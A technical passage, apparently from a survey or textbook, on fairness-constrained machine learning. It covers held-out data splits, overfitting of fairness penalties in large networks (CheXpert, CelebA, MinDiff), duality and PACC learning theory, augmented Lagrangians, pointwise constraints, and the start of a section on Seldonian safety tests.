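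Cotter and colleagues also ran a version based on the ordinary Lagrangian (Algorithm 4). Using two data sets instead of one lowered the test violation from 0.029 to 0.006 on COMPAS and from 0.013 to 0.008 on Adult. On Business Entity Resolution, the violation stayed at about 0.04 while the error rose from 23.2% to 26.7%. On Communities and Crime, the ordinary Lagrangian with one data set had a test violation of only 0.001 and an error of 18.1%, which is 1.8 points lower than the error of the proxy-Lagrangian with two data sets. Splitting the data was therefore not the only way to get close to the limit. Cotter and colleagues did not compare it with the simplest alternative, keeping all the data together and tightening the limit.

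### Half the data for each player

Splitting Communities and Crime in half leaves about 730 examples to fit a linear model with 140 features. Some of the extra error probably comes from this loss of data and some from satisfying the constraints more fully. The experiments cannot separate the two causes, because they do not include a one-data-set model trained on half the examples.

Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples in the validation set, which is used to check the constraints. With half as many examples, the standard error of a measured rate is about 40% higher. Separation removes most of the bias that comes from fitting the model and checking its constraints on the same examples, but for a simple model with little bias, the added noise can outweigh this benefit. The split does not have to be equal. A larger validation set makes the constraint check more reliable but leaves less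 data for training, which makes the model less accurate.

Training can also overfit the validation set, as Cotter and colleagues acknowledge. The multipliers can fit far less noise than a network's parameters can, but the procedure uses the validation set in every round and again to choose the final mixture from 100 saved models. In the grid version, the bound covers the choice of mixture because it holds for all the models at once. It does not cover a user who tries several architectures or learning rates and keeps the one with the best validation results. That user needs a third dataset to get an unbiased estimate of the final violation.

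### Later tests

Xue and colleagues compared the two-data-set method with their calibrated constraints, using logistic regression on the Adult data set. With a limit on the difference in selection rates, splitting the data satisfied the population constraint only slightly more often than the plain empirical constraint did, and the classification error varied more between runs. They then used data on credit-card defaults, comparing people with and without a graduate degree. Splitting again made the constraint hold more often, but it increased the error and did not reach the 75% to 95% reliability of the calibrated constraints.

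These results fit the theory. The validation constraint is a sample average with no margin, so it would fail on the true distribution about half the time even without overfitting. Logistic regression is also a simple model, so the split has little overfitting to prevent. Adding a margin to the validation constraint would address the remaining noise, much as the order-statistic rule does for a threshold chosen on held-out cases.

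Other papers keep the two-step form of Woodworth and colleagues. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) uses it with group labels that are deliberately noisy to protect privacy, and modifies the correction on the second data set. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) studies classifiers that should rely on the same features in two environments. It proves that, in its setting, no method that perfectly fits the training data learns such a classifier. Its alternative trains one linear classifier per environment on half the data, then learns only two numbers for combining the classifiers under the constraint.

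The protection depends on not fitting the model's parameters to the held-out data. When *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) applied a fairness penalty directly to a held-out set, fairness on the test set got worse, probably because the networks overfitted the penalty.

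## Chest X-rays: networks that meet the constraint by fitting the training set

A large neural network can fit its training data without errors. Every group's training error rate is then zero, so the network satisfies any limit on the difference between these rates. The unconstrained COMPAS network in the previous section nearly did this.

Suppose a hospital wants the miss rates for men and women to differ by at most five percentage points. The network detects all 900 ill men and all 300 ill women in the training set, but misses 8% of new male patients and 20% of new female patients who are ill. The difference is zero in training and 12 points in use. Once the network fits the training data, a multiplier based on the training difference falls to zero, and the constraint stops influencing training. A smooth surrogate does not help, because the network gives ill training patients of both sexes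 probabilities close to 1. A cap on the miss rate fails in the same way.

Demographic parity avoids this problem because it limits the gap between groups' selection rates, whether or not the decisions are correct. If 30% of the men and 20% of the women in the training set have positive labels, a network that fits every label selects 30% and 20%. This gap breaks a five-point limit, so the multiplier keeps rising until the network gets some training labels wrong. Parity can still fail on new data, because a flexible network can reject a few men it has memorised while still selecting new men who resemble them.

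### The CheXpert experiment

In 2021, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues tested fairness penalties on large image networks in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. Earlier tests had mostly used linear models or small networks. The team trained a DenseNet-121 network on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, to detect five conditions, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and fluid around the lungs. They randomly assigned 80% of the images with known age and sex to training and 20% to validation. The test set was 234 separate images that radiologists had labelled.

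They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Three penalties with fixed weights were meant to make the network equally good for both sexes:

- The equal-loss penalty is the difference between the average training losses for men and women.
- The equalised-odds penalty adds up the differences in false-positive and false-negative rates, using predicted probabilities in place of counts.
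- The disparate-impact penalty compares the average predicted probabilities for men and women, much like demographic parity.

They also tried applying each penalty to the validation set and using a "min-max" method that always trains on the sex with the higher loss. The table gives the absolute difference between men's and women's AUC, averaged over the five conditions.

| Method | Training | Validation | Test |
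|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss on validation data | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalised odds on validation data | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Disparate impact on validation data | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |
| Min-max | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

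Cherepanova and colleagues concluded that the network looked fair in training only because it had overfitted, so the penalties had nothing to correct. The network did overfit, with an average AUC of about 0.95 in training and 0.75 in validation. But it did not fit the training data perfectly, so this case only approximates a trivially satisfied constraint.

The penalties were also poor substitutes for a limit on the AUC gap. Applying them to the validation data slightly increased the gap on those same images. The equalised-odds penalty also wrongly divides the false positives by everyone in the group instead of by the healthy people. If the false-positive rate is 10% for both sexes, but 90% of the men and 60% of the women are healthy, the false-positive part of the penalty is 0.03 when it should be zero.

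### How much 234 images can show

The test set had about 129 images of men and 105 of women. Suppose a quarter of them show a given condition and the network's true AUC is 0.8 for both sexes. By a standard formula, the measured difference in AUC would then have a standard error of about 0.075, and its absolute value would average about 0.06. Chance alone could produce every test figure in the table, from 0.028 to 0.091.

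All the methods used the same test images, so some of this noise cancels when we compare them. Even so, the results were unstable. Raising the weight on the disparate-impact penalty from 100 to 1,000 increased the test gap for consolidation from 0.007 to 0.106.

The validation set had nearly 45,000 images, which reduces the standard error to about 0.006. The average gaps on this set were at most 0.011 for every method in the table, although randomly flipping the labels of one sex raised the gap to as much as 0.028. These results give little sign that the penalties made the network less fair on new images from the same source. However, a random split by image can put X-rays of the same patient in both the training and validation sets, which makes the validation data less independent of the training data.

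The labels also differed, because software extracted the training and validation labels from written reports, whereas radiologists labelled the test images directly. The unpenalised network's average AUC was higher on the test set (0.80) than on the validation set (0.75), which suggests that the two sets differed in more than size. Part of the larger test gap may therefore come from a change in what the labels measure.

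The equal-loss penalty reduced the gap between the sexes for consolidation on the test set from 0.088 to 0.016, but differences between age groups grew. Cherepanova and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", where a model becomes fairer for one attribute at the expense of another. The mechanism is plausible, but splitting 234 images by age leaves very few in each group.

### Faces the network has not seen

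The face-recognition experiments give stronger evidence, because the test set had more than 9,000 photographs. The networks were trained to recognise 9,177 celebrities from CelebA and then tested on matching photographs of 1,000 other people. Without a penalty, the smaller network was more accurate for men than for women, by 3.0 points in training and 4.6 points in testing.

An equal-loss penalty brought training accuracy to 79.7% for men and 80.2% for women, but the test gap fell only to 4.3 points. Doubling the penalty reduced training accuracy to about 33% and still left a test gap of 4.0 points. Here the constraint had a real difference to correct and made training accuracy much worse, but little of the improvement carried over to new people.

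Cherepanova and colleagues attributed the failure to overfitting after testing another possible explanation, that the network had become fairer only in its final classification layer, which face-recognition systems discard after training. When they used that layer on new photographs of people from the training set, the gap still did not improve.

Another method made the larger network separate women's identities by a wider margin. The gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people from the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 on new people. Validating only on people from the training set would therefore have made the method appear to work. On faces labelled by race, the smaller network's version of this method was less accurate than the original for all four groups, with losses from 2.6 points for Indian faces to 4.6 for Asian faces.

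A cruder method, randomly swapping the identity labels on 30% of men's training images, did better. It reduced the smaller network's gap in test accuracy between men and women from 4.6 to 3.0 points, raising women's accuracy by 0.8 points and lowering men's by the same amount.

### Larger networks turn MinDiff off

In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) directly tested how network size affects MinDiff, a method in a TensorFlow toolkit that aims to give two groups the same false-negative rate. MinDiff measures the distance between the two groups' distributions of network scores for positive cases and adds λ times that distance to the training loss.

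The task was to detect blond hair in CelebA photographs. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and ordinary networks missed far more blond men than blond women. The team varied the network's width, meaning the number of channels in its first block. Networks with a width of about 11 or more could fit the training data perfectly.

With a width of 5, MinDiff reduced the test gap in false-negative rates from 48.8 to 37.1 points. With a width of 64, it reduced the gap only from 42.5 to 41.6, well within the variation between runs. In the training curves, an over-parameterised network's loss and false-negative gap both reached zero on the training data after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps, so MinDiff had nothing left to reduce. But MinDiff also had little effect on CelebA at a width of 9, which is still too small for a perfect fit, where it reduced the gap by only about two points.

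The remedies are meant to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Weight decay penalises large parameters, and early stopping ends training when the validation loss starts to rise. Flooding replaces the loss L with |L − b| + b, so training pushes the loss back up whenever it falls below b. The network then keeps making some errors on the training set, and these can differ between groups, which leaves a difference for MinDiff to reduce.

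To compare the results, Veldanda and colleagues gave each sex its own decision threshold, chosen so that the two false-negative rates differed by at most ten percentage points. The table shows the percentage of test cases each network misclassified with these thresholds.

| Training method | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff (λ = 1.5) | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
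| MinDiff and weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff and flooding (b = 0.1) | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

Early stopping and flooding made the largest network the best of the three. MinDiff seems to have contributed. With early stopping, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the largest network's error from 5.45% to 4.70%. Without early stopping, the same change raised the error slightly, from 5.88% to 6.07%.

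The best remedy depended on the data. On Waterbirds, a set of artificial images of birds on land or water backgrounds, early stopping and weight decay worked well but flooding helped little. Smaller training batches helped only near the network width at which a perfect fit became possible. The stopping rule also mattered on CelebA, where the largest network's error was 6.80% instead of 4.70% when early stopping followed the total validation loss, including the MinDiff term.

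A network with more parameters than training cases does not always fit those cases perfectly. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes a constraint under which rejected people in each group have the same chance of acceptance after a limited effort to improve. The paper reports no overfitting in a five-layer network with 200 units per layer, trained on about 800 German credit records. With the equal-loss version of the paper's penalty, the error rate was 13.2% on the training data and 13.0% on the test data.

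This result does not contradict the mechanism, because the network still made training errors and the constraint applied to its predictions, not its errors. The difference between groups also rose from 0.015 in training to 0.047 in testing, but with only about 200 people in the test set, this could easily be noise.

### Retraining only the last layer

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) replied to the CheXpert study in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. They first train a network without a fairness constraint. They then freeze everything except the last layer, and train a new last layer with a fairness penalty on a balanced set of images. For CelebA, this set has 1,569 images for each combination of sex and hair colour.

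Their results show the trivially satisfied constraint more clearly than the CheXpert results do. When they trained the whole network with an equalised-odds penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so the gap there (the larger of the differences between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates) was zero. On test data, the gap was 49.9 points. Training only the last layer gave a gap of 3.1 points on training data and 10.7 on test data, but test accuracy fell from 91.4% to 89.2%. The test set has only 180 blond men, but the standard error of their miss rate is at most 3.7 points, too small to explain the drop in the test gap.

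With a new last layer trained on validation images, the test gap was 32.7 points without balancing or a penalty, 20.7 with balancing alone, and 15.3 with the penalty alone. On UTKFace, where the task was to classify people as older or younger than about 35, the full method reduced the test gap from 14.1 to 2.6 points but also lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.1%.

The method can work only if the frozen layers already contain the information needed to treat both groups well. To check this, Mao and colleagues took a network that was 27% accurate for its worst group and fitted a new last layer to a balanced set of 428 images showing only hair. On other hair-only images, the refitted network's worst-group accuracy was 86%. Removing the faces and backgrounds made the task easier, but the original network had clearly learned to recognise hair colour.

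The last layer of the ResNet-18 network that Mao and colleagues used has only about 1,000 of the network's 11 million parameters. This limits how much noise it can fit, much as having only four numbers limits the correction for equalised odds. But the small number of parameters cannot fully explain why retraining the last layer prevented overfitting, because retraining any other block of layers except the input layer also prevented it, and the largest of these blocks has about eight million parameters. Balancing the data probably accounts for part of the improvement.

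### A bound on fairness overfitting

Laakom and colleagues bound the generalisation error by how much the trained network reveals about its training data. For demographic parity, with n training cases and group shares p₀ and p₁, the simplest version of their bound is approximately

average generalisation error ≤ (1/p₀ + 1/p₁) √(I/(2n)).

In the bound, I is the mutual information, measured in nats, between the network's parameters and the features and group memberships of the training cases. It measures how much information the parameters contain about those cases. I excludes the labels because demographic parity does not use them. With 2,500 cases and I equal to 10 nats, the bound is 0.18 for two equal groups and 0.94 for a 95 to 5 split. The bound for equalised odds depends on the smallest combination of group and label, so a rare outcome in a small group makes that bound much looser.

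For a large network, the value of I can be so high that the bound is useless, so Laakom and colleagues derive another version that they can estimate by experiment. They arrange the data in pairs and flip a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The new bound depends on how much the difference between the two halves' fairness losses reveals about a coin flip. They estimated this bound from 1,050 training runs for each sample size, and it closely followed the measured error.

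As stated, however, this second version cannot hold for every algorithm. A coin flip contains at most ln 2, or 0.69, nats of information, so if the bound uses the whole sample at once, as the theorem allows, it can never exceed about 0.094 for 2,500 training cases in two equal groups. But a network could memorise the training set, give everyone in it a score of 0.5, and score everyone else 1 or 0 according to their group, which would make its true generalisation error close to 1. The estimates may still be a useful sign of overfitting, but they do not guarantee a limit on the generalisation error.

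The theory suggests balancing the groups, so Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of each training batch from each group. The table shows the average difference between predictions for men and women on COMPAS test data. One method penalises this difference, while the other, HSIC, penalises any statistical dependence between predictions and gender.

| Training cases | Direct penalty | Direct penalty, balanced | HSIC | HSIC, balanced |
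|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.101 | 0.059 |
| 500 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.098 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.101 | 0.022 |
| 2,500 | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0.098 | 0.008 |

The direct penalty's test difference shrinks as the sample grows, as expected if much of the difference comes from overfitting. HSIC's difference stays near 0.10 without balancing, even with ten times as much data. Most of that difference was therefore probably present in the training data too, and balancing helped mainly by making the penalty more effective during training. The direct penalty shows a similar pattern on the Adult data, where its test difference was about 0.038 with both 7,500 and 20,000 training cases, and balancing reduced it to about 0.020 at both sizes.

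## A learning theory for constraints: when the sampled problem can be trusted

A model that rejects everyone satisfies demographic parity on any data, so a small generalisation error on the constraint does not make a model useful. A theory of constrained learning must also compare the model's loss with the lowest loss that the constraints allow. Chamon and Ribeiro put both requirements into one definition, probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learning. Let P be the lowest population loss among models that satisfy every population constraint. A class of models is PACC learnable if, for any error ε, any failure probability δ and any distributions, some training rule with enough samples returns a model that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

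population loss ≤ P + ε,
population value of each constraint ≤ ε.

Without the second line, and with P as the lowest loss overall, this is the classical definition of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class of yes-or-no classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, as it is for linear classifiers on a fixed number of features. Chamon and Ribeiro's first theorem is that the same classes are PACC learnable from a number of samples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Halving the error takes four times the data, as it does without constraints.

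### A sampled problem that always picks the wrong model

The theorem also states that minimising the loss on the sample subject to the constraints on the sample works. Chamon and colleagues later published a counterexample. In it, two models with population losses of 1/16 and 1/8 both satisfy two population constraints, and the better model satisfies them with equality. On the sample, the better model's constraint values are t and −t, where t is an average of random numbers between −1/2 and 1/2. Unless t is exactly zero, one of these values is positive and violates its constraint, so the better model is ruled out with probability 1, however large the sample is.

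Loosening the sample constraints fixes the rule. If every sample average lies within ζ of its population value, and training allows sample violations of up to ζ, the best feasible model always satisfies the loosened constraints. The model that training selects then has a population loss of at most P + 2ζ and violates each constraint by at most 2ζ. The equivalence between PAC and PACC learning therefore still holds, but with a different rule from the one in the theorem.

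Chamon and colleagues also tightened the definition so that the loss may not fall more than a small amount below P. A model with a loss below P must be violating a constraint, and sometimes a tiny violation lowers the loss a lot. Loosening the limits can allow such a model. How far its loss falls below P depends on how sensitive the best loss is to the limits.

For a neural network, the sampled problem is also computationally difficult because it is non-convex, and even finding one feasible set of parameters can be hard. Gradient descent usually finds a low loss, but it provides no simple way to move a network to the nearest fair one.

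### Maximising over the multipliers

The dual approach replaces the constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones. Let L̂(θ, λ) be the Lagrangian computed on the sample. The empirical dual problem is

D̂ = max over λ ≥ 0 of [min over θ of L̂(θ, λ)].

The inner minimum is ordinary training with fixed weights on the constraints. With one constraint, each model's Lagrangian is a straight line in λ that starts at the model's loss and has a slope equal to its constraint value. The inner minimum is the lowest of these lines at each λ, so it is concave and any local maximum is also global. Its slope is the constraint value of the model that training returns, so raising λ after a violation and lowering it when there is slack moves λ towards the maximum.

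The multiplier λ can change a lot during training. Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier while limiting its loss on deliberately perturbed images. The multiplier rose above 200 early on and ended between 0 and 0.5.

The peak can lie below the best feasible loss, and the difference is the duality gap. In the two-model example from the 80% rule case, model A has 10% error and a constraint value of +0.04, while model B has 14% error and a constraint value of −0.04. Their lines cross at λ = 0.5, at a height of 12%. The dual value is therefore 12%, but the only feasible model, B, has 14% error, so the duality gap is 2 percentage points.

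A random mixture of A and B closes this gap, and so does a richer class of models. Suppose model C copies A's decisions in one region of the input space and B's everywhere else. If no single input has positive probability, a theorem by Lyapunov guarantees that some region accounts for exactly half of A's error and constraint value and exactly half of B's. With that region, C has an error of 12% and a constraint value of zero, and unlike the random mixture, it always gives identical applicants the same answer. A class that contains every combination of this kind is called decomposable. Under mild conditions, such a class has no duality gap, even with non-convex losses.

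### What the bound depends on

Neural networks cannot reproduce every splice exactly, but large ones can come close. For a class that approximates a decomposable one, Chamon and colleagues prove that

|P − D̂| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)

with probability at least 1 − (3m + 2)δ, where m is the number of constraints.

| Term | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| ζ | Largest difference between a sample average and its population value, over all models | More data or a smaller class |
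| ν | Error in approximating averages of models, and limits of such averages, by a single model | A richer class |
| M | How quickly the losses change with the model's output | Smoother losses |
| Δ | Largest total of the multipliers, in the sample or the population | Looser limits |

The smallest sample, often that of a minority group, usually determines ζ. Δ measures how much the loss would improve if the limits were looser. If some model satisfies every constraint with a margin ξ, and losses lie between 0 and 1, then Δ is at most 1/ξ. With Mν = 0.01 and ζ = 0.037, the bound is 0.07 if Δ is 0.5. If we know only that the margin is 0.1, Δ could be as large as 10, which raises the bound to 0.52.

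M is finite only if a small change in a score causes a small change in the loss. A rate constraint counts decisions, which can flip when a score changes slightly, so the theorem does not directly cover it. Chamon and colleagues replace the count with a sigmoid average and add an assumption about the margin around the decision threshold. Without that assumption, the guarantee covers only the sigmoid average.

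### A class that grows with the sample

Enlarging the class reduces ν but increases ζ. With a fixed class, more data removes only ζ, leaving an error of up to (1 + Δ)Mν. "Near-PACC" refers to a guarantee with this kind of leftover error.

*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* avoids the compromise by defining the problem over a large class of functions and training over a smaller one. The large class consists of all functions built from a suitable kernel, such as the RBF kernel in the covariance case. It can approximate any splice as closely as desired, which the paper shows is enough for a zero duality gap, even though the class does not contain every splice. Training searches only the functions whose norm, a measure of complexity, is at most Q, which grows with the sample size n but more slowly than √n.

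The recommended choice is Q = n^(1/4). For an RBF kernel, the complexity term in the sampling error is then at most Q/√n, which is 0.1 with 10,000 cases and 0.01 with 100 million. The dual value converges to P, but slowly. Under a favourable condition on the problem, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for a fixed class.

The required sample size also depends on the unknown distribution. The paper proves that no single sample size is enough for every distribution when the class is this rich, even without constraints. The theorem therefore shows that the method works given enough data, but a hospital could not use it to decide how many records to collect. The theorem also assumes Lipschitz losses, which again excludes exact counts.

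### Good multipliers and an infeasible model

Closing the duality gap gives the right value for the best loss, but training can still return a model that violates the constraint. In this example, the duality gap is zero and the correct multiplier is λ = 0.5. Models A, B and C all have a Lagrangian value of 12% at that multiplier, so training may return any of them, including A, which violates the constraint by 0.04.

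Chamon and colleagues' guarantee for the last round of training covers only the value of the Lagrangian. To guarantee feasibility, they draw a model at random from all the rounds. The multiplier starts at zero and each round adds the step size η times the violation, so after T rounds the average violation is at most λ/(ηT), where λ is the final multiplier. With λ = 0.5, η = 0.01 and 5,000 rounds, the average violation on the sample is at most 0.01. The bound on the true distribution also includes the sampling error ζ.

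With several constraints, the models that tie may all be infeasible. Suppose one model has constraint values of +0.04 and −0.04, another has −0.04 and +0.04, and both have an error of 10%. A third model strictly satisfies both constraints but has an error of 14%. Setting both multipliers to zero gives the highest dual value, 10%, and the only models that reach it each violate one constraint. The multipliers only ensure that some average of the tied models is feasible.

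The paper on universally learnable classes measures this problem with a "closure–realization gap", the distance between the constraint values that the dual solution requires and those that a single minimising model can achieve. For A and B alone, the gap is 0.04. The gap is zero if the dual function has no kink at its peak, because every minimising model then has the same constraint values. The paper also constructs a problem with a gap of 1/4, in which the returned model can violate the constraint by 1/4 however much data there is.

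Even with a zero gap, its feasibility guarantee holds only if the models that minimise the sample Lagrangian approach those that minimise the population Lagrangian. The guarantee also applies only to a learner that chooses among tied models by their constraint values, whereas ordinary training returns whichever one it finds.

*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, ICLR 2024) gives a more encouraging result. According to the summary in *AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025), the models from dual training can be near-feasible and near-optimal without randomisation if the model class is rich enough. The idea is to treat training the network as an approximation to a convex problem over functions. When the loss is strongly convex in the model's output, that problem has a single minimiser, so two very different models cannot tie as A and B do.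 This helps explain why the last model often works well in practice, but it is less reassuring for sigmoid constraints, which are not convex.

### A quadratic penalty that breaks the tie

AL-CoLe, the method of Boero and colleagues, changes the Lagrangian itself. For a constraint value g, the augmented Lagrangian adds

λg + αg² if g ≥ −λ/(2α), and −λ²/(4α) otherwise,

where α is a positive weight. The squared term makes large violations disproportionately expensive, while the second case stops it from penalising a model for having too much slack. The table compares the two versions on the same three models.

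| Model | Error | Constraint value | Ordinary Lagrangian, λ = 0.5 | Augmented Lagrangian, λ = 0 and α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | +0.04 | 12% | 18% |
| B | 14% | −0.04 | 12% | 14% |
| C | 12% | 0 | 12% | 12% |

The augmented version picks C. If the class contains only A and B, it picks B, and its value of 14% equals the best feasible loss, so the duality gap disappears even without a richer class.

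Boero and colleagues prove that this holds generally under smoothness and regularity conditions, and that the bound on the final loss then has no term for the richness of the class. They conclude that such problems are PACC learnable, not just near-PACC learnable. With one constraint, the bound is (2 + Δ)ζ + αζ², where Δ and α are each the larger of their sample and population values. The bound goes to zero only if the sample values stay bounded as the data grow, which the stated assumptions do not ensure.

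They also prove that the successive models become feasible on the sample, so no mixture is needed. If the multipliers stay bounded, the models' losses also approach the best feasible loss. Both results assume that each round comes ever closer to the global minimum of a non-convex function. The bounded-multiplier result also needs losses and models with continuous second derivatives, which rules out exact counts and networks with the common ReLU activation.

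The experiment used COMPAS and limited how much predicted probabilities changed on average when a person's recorded gender or race changed. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the multipliers oscillated and the last model was less accurate and less fair than AL-CoLe's. Changing the recorded gender flipped 1.5% of predictions with AL-CoLe, down from 7.6%. A random mixture of the ordinary method's models did about as well as AL-CoLe's single model, as the theory would suggest.

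### When the requirement is an equality

In its strict form, demographic parity is an equality rather than an upper limit. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* extends the dual theory to this case. The algorithm changes only slightly, with an update that now lets the multiplier go below zero. Larger changes are needed in the theory, because the earlier results rely on a model that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and no model can satisfy an equality that way.

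Rewriting the equality as an inequality, by requiring the squared difference to be at most zero, still leaves no slack. Allowing a difference between −0.01 and +0.01 does create slack, but somebody has to choose the tolerance, and its effect on the solution is hard to predict.

The paper instead assumes that, for each combination of constraint values close to zero, some model attains it in the sample and some model attains it in the population. Its bound on |P − D̂| has the same kinds of terms as before, plus one that depends on how far the parameters of a nearly feasible model can be from those of an exactly feasible one. For example, if the difference in selection rates equaled θ³, a model with a difference of 0.001 would have θ = 0.1, while parity requires θ = 0. This distance does not matter when all the constraints are upper limits, because slightly stricter limits keep the model inside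 the feasible set. Like the earlier theorem, the bound covers only the value, not the final model.

On COMPAS, the equality version gave the smallest differences between groups' selection rates, about the same as a two-sided limit of 0.0001. A limit of 0.01 left noticeably larger differences. The equality version's practical advantage is therefore mainly that users need not choose a tolerance. The experiment equalised sigmoid averages rather than the counts themselves.

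### A multiplier for every case

A model can satisfy every constraint on average and still violate at least one of them in each individual case. Suppose a model must keep each of two kinds of error at or below 1 on average. If the errors are 0 and 2 in half of the cases and 2 and 0 in the other half, both averages are exactly 1, but every case has one error above 1.

Chamon and Ribeiro tested a pointwise alternative on the Adult income data. A small network trained without constraints changed about 8% of its test predictions when the recorded gender changed. They then limited the change in predicted probabilities for each training example separately, and more than 99% of test predictions stayed the same when the recorded gender changed. The multipliers were largest where the constraint was hardest to satisfy. Non-white people, people born outside the United States and married people were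 over-represented among the fifth of people with the largest multipliers.

Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, develop a theory for such constraints. The multiplier becomes a function λ(z) of the case z, and the Lagrangian is

E[ℓ₀(z; θ)] + E[λ(z) ℓ(z; θ)].

The best multiplier λ(z) equals the sensitivity of the loss to the constraint at z, divided by the probability of seeing z. Suppose two groups make up 1% and 99% of the population, and the loss has a total sensitivity of 0.5 to the constraints on each group. The multipliers are then 50 for the rare group and about 0.5 for the common one.

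If no multiplier exceeds γ, then with high probability the sample and population dual values differ by at most 2ζ₀ + γζ, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors of the objective and the constraint loss. With ζ = 0.01, the second term is 0.5 when γ is 50 and 0.005 when γ is 0.5. Unlike the bound for two data sets, this bound depends on the largest multiplier and not on the number of multipliers.

### Rare cases that decide the answer

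Boero and colleagues use a one-parameter example to show what can go wrong. The task is to minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for every case x between 0 and 1. Because x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the true solution is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. On a sample, the solution is the smallest x observed.

If x is spread evenly, the smallest of 1,000 values is typically about 0.001, and the sampled problem is almost exact. If small values are instead very rare, with the share of cases below x equal to e^(1 − 1/x), the smallest of 1,000 values is about 0.13, and the smallest of a million is still about 0.07. With a million cases, the sampled solution has a loss of about 0.87 instead of 1.

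This solution violates the constraint in about one case in a million, so it easily passes the feasibility half of the PACC definition. It fails the stricter optimality half because its loss is lower than any truly feasible model can achieve. The definition limits the share of cases that violate the constraint but not the size of each violation, which would be 0.07 at x = 0.

### Relaxing the constraints that cost most

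The bound suggests capping every multiplier at γ during training, which is a simple remedy. Boero and colleagues prove that the capped problem is the dual of one in which each case may exceed its limit, with a penalty of γ per unit of excess. Training then violates a constraint when satisfying it would raise the objective by more than the penalty avoided. Penalties of this form tend to concentrate the violations in a few cases, so Boero and colleagues call the relaxation sparse.

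How sparse the violations are depends on the problem. In the example with evenly spread x, the capped solution is θ = 2/(2 + γ). A cap of 18 gives θ = 0.1, which violates the constraint in 10% of cases. A cap of 198 reduces this to 1% but makes the γζ term in the bound 11 times as large. The guarantee compares the sample with the relaxed population problem, so the original constraints can fail even when the sampling error is small.

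For neural networks, the theory again has a leftover term that depends on how rich the model class is, and it assumes losses that are convex in the model's output. It guarantees that at least one minimiser of the sample Lagrangian is nearly feasible, but not that training finds it. Boero and colleagues note that the result of Elenter and colleagues covers every minimiser for average constraints, and they leave the pointwise version to future work.

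Their experiment used FLORA-Bench, where the task is to predict whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding problem. Most of the problems came from the MBPP collection, and far fewer came from HumanEval. The constraint limited the prediction loss on every training example. As the theory predicts, the HumanEval examples received larger multipliers.

With multipliers capped at 1, test loss on HumanEval was 11.2% lower than with ordinary training, and accuracy was 10.0% higher in relative terms. On MBPP, the loss rose by 41.1%, but accuracy fell by only 0.7%. Most of the extra loss came from examples that the model still classified correctly but with less confidence.

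Without the cap, nearly every test example had a loss below 1.5, whereas ordinary training left some examples with much larger losses. But a loss of 1.5 means the model gives the correct answer a probability of only 22%. A yes-or-no prediction is right only when the loss is below about 0.69, so a model can meet a limit of 1.5 on every example and still get many wrong.

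## Predicting student grades: a safety test that can refuse to return a model

The theory in the previous section describes what training returns when the sample is large enough and the model class is rich enough. A user with one data set usually cannot check either condition. The algorithm in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gets its guarantee from a separate safety test after training. The test checks the trained model on held-out data, and the algorithm returns the model only if the test gives enough confidence that the model meets the constraint. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

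They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a function g(θ), which is positive when model θ behaves unacceptably, and a tolerated failure probability δ. An algorithm a that receives data D must then satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the random draw of the data. If 1,000 users each drew their own sample and set δ at 5%, at most about 50 should receive a model that violates the constraint. A refusal counts as meeting the constraint, so an algorithm that always refuses satisfies the definition. A useful algorithm must also return good models reasonably often.

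### From data to a model or a refusal

The main example predicts university students' grades from their entrance exams. The prediction error is the predicted grade minus the actual grade, and the constraint limits the difference between women's and men's average errors to ε. The model may predict higher grades for one sex if that sex really earns them, but it may not overrate one sex relative to the other. The algorithm has four steps:

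1. Put 20% of the data in a candidate set and 80% in a safety set.
2. On the candidate set, find the model with the lowest squared error among those likely to pass the test.
3. On the safety set, pair each woman with a man, subtract his prediction error from hers, and compute an upper confidence bound on the average difference in each direction.
4. Return the model if both bounds are at most ε. Otherwise return "no solution found".

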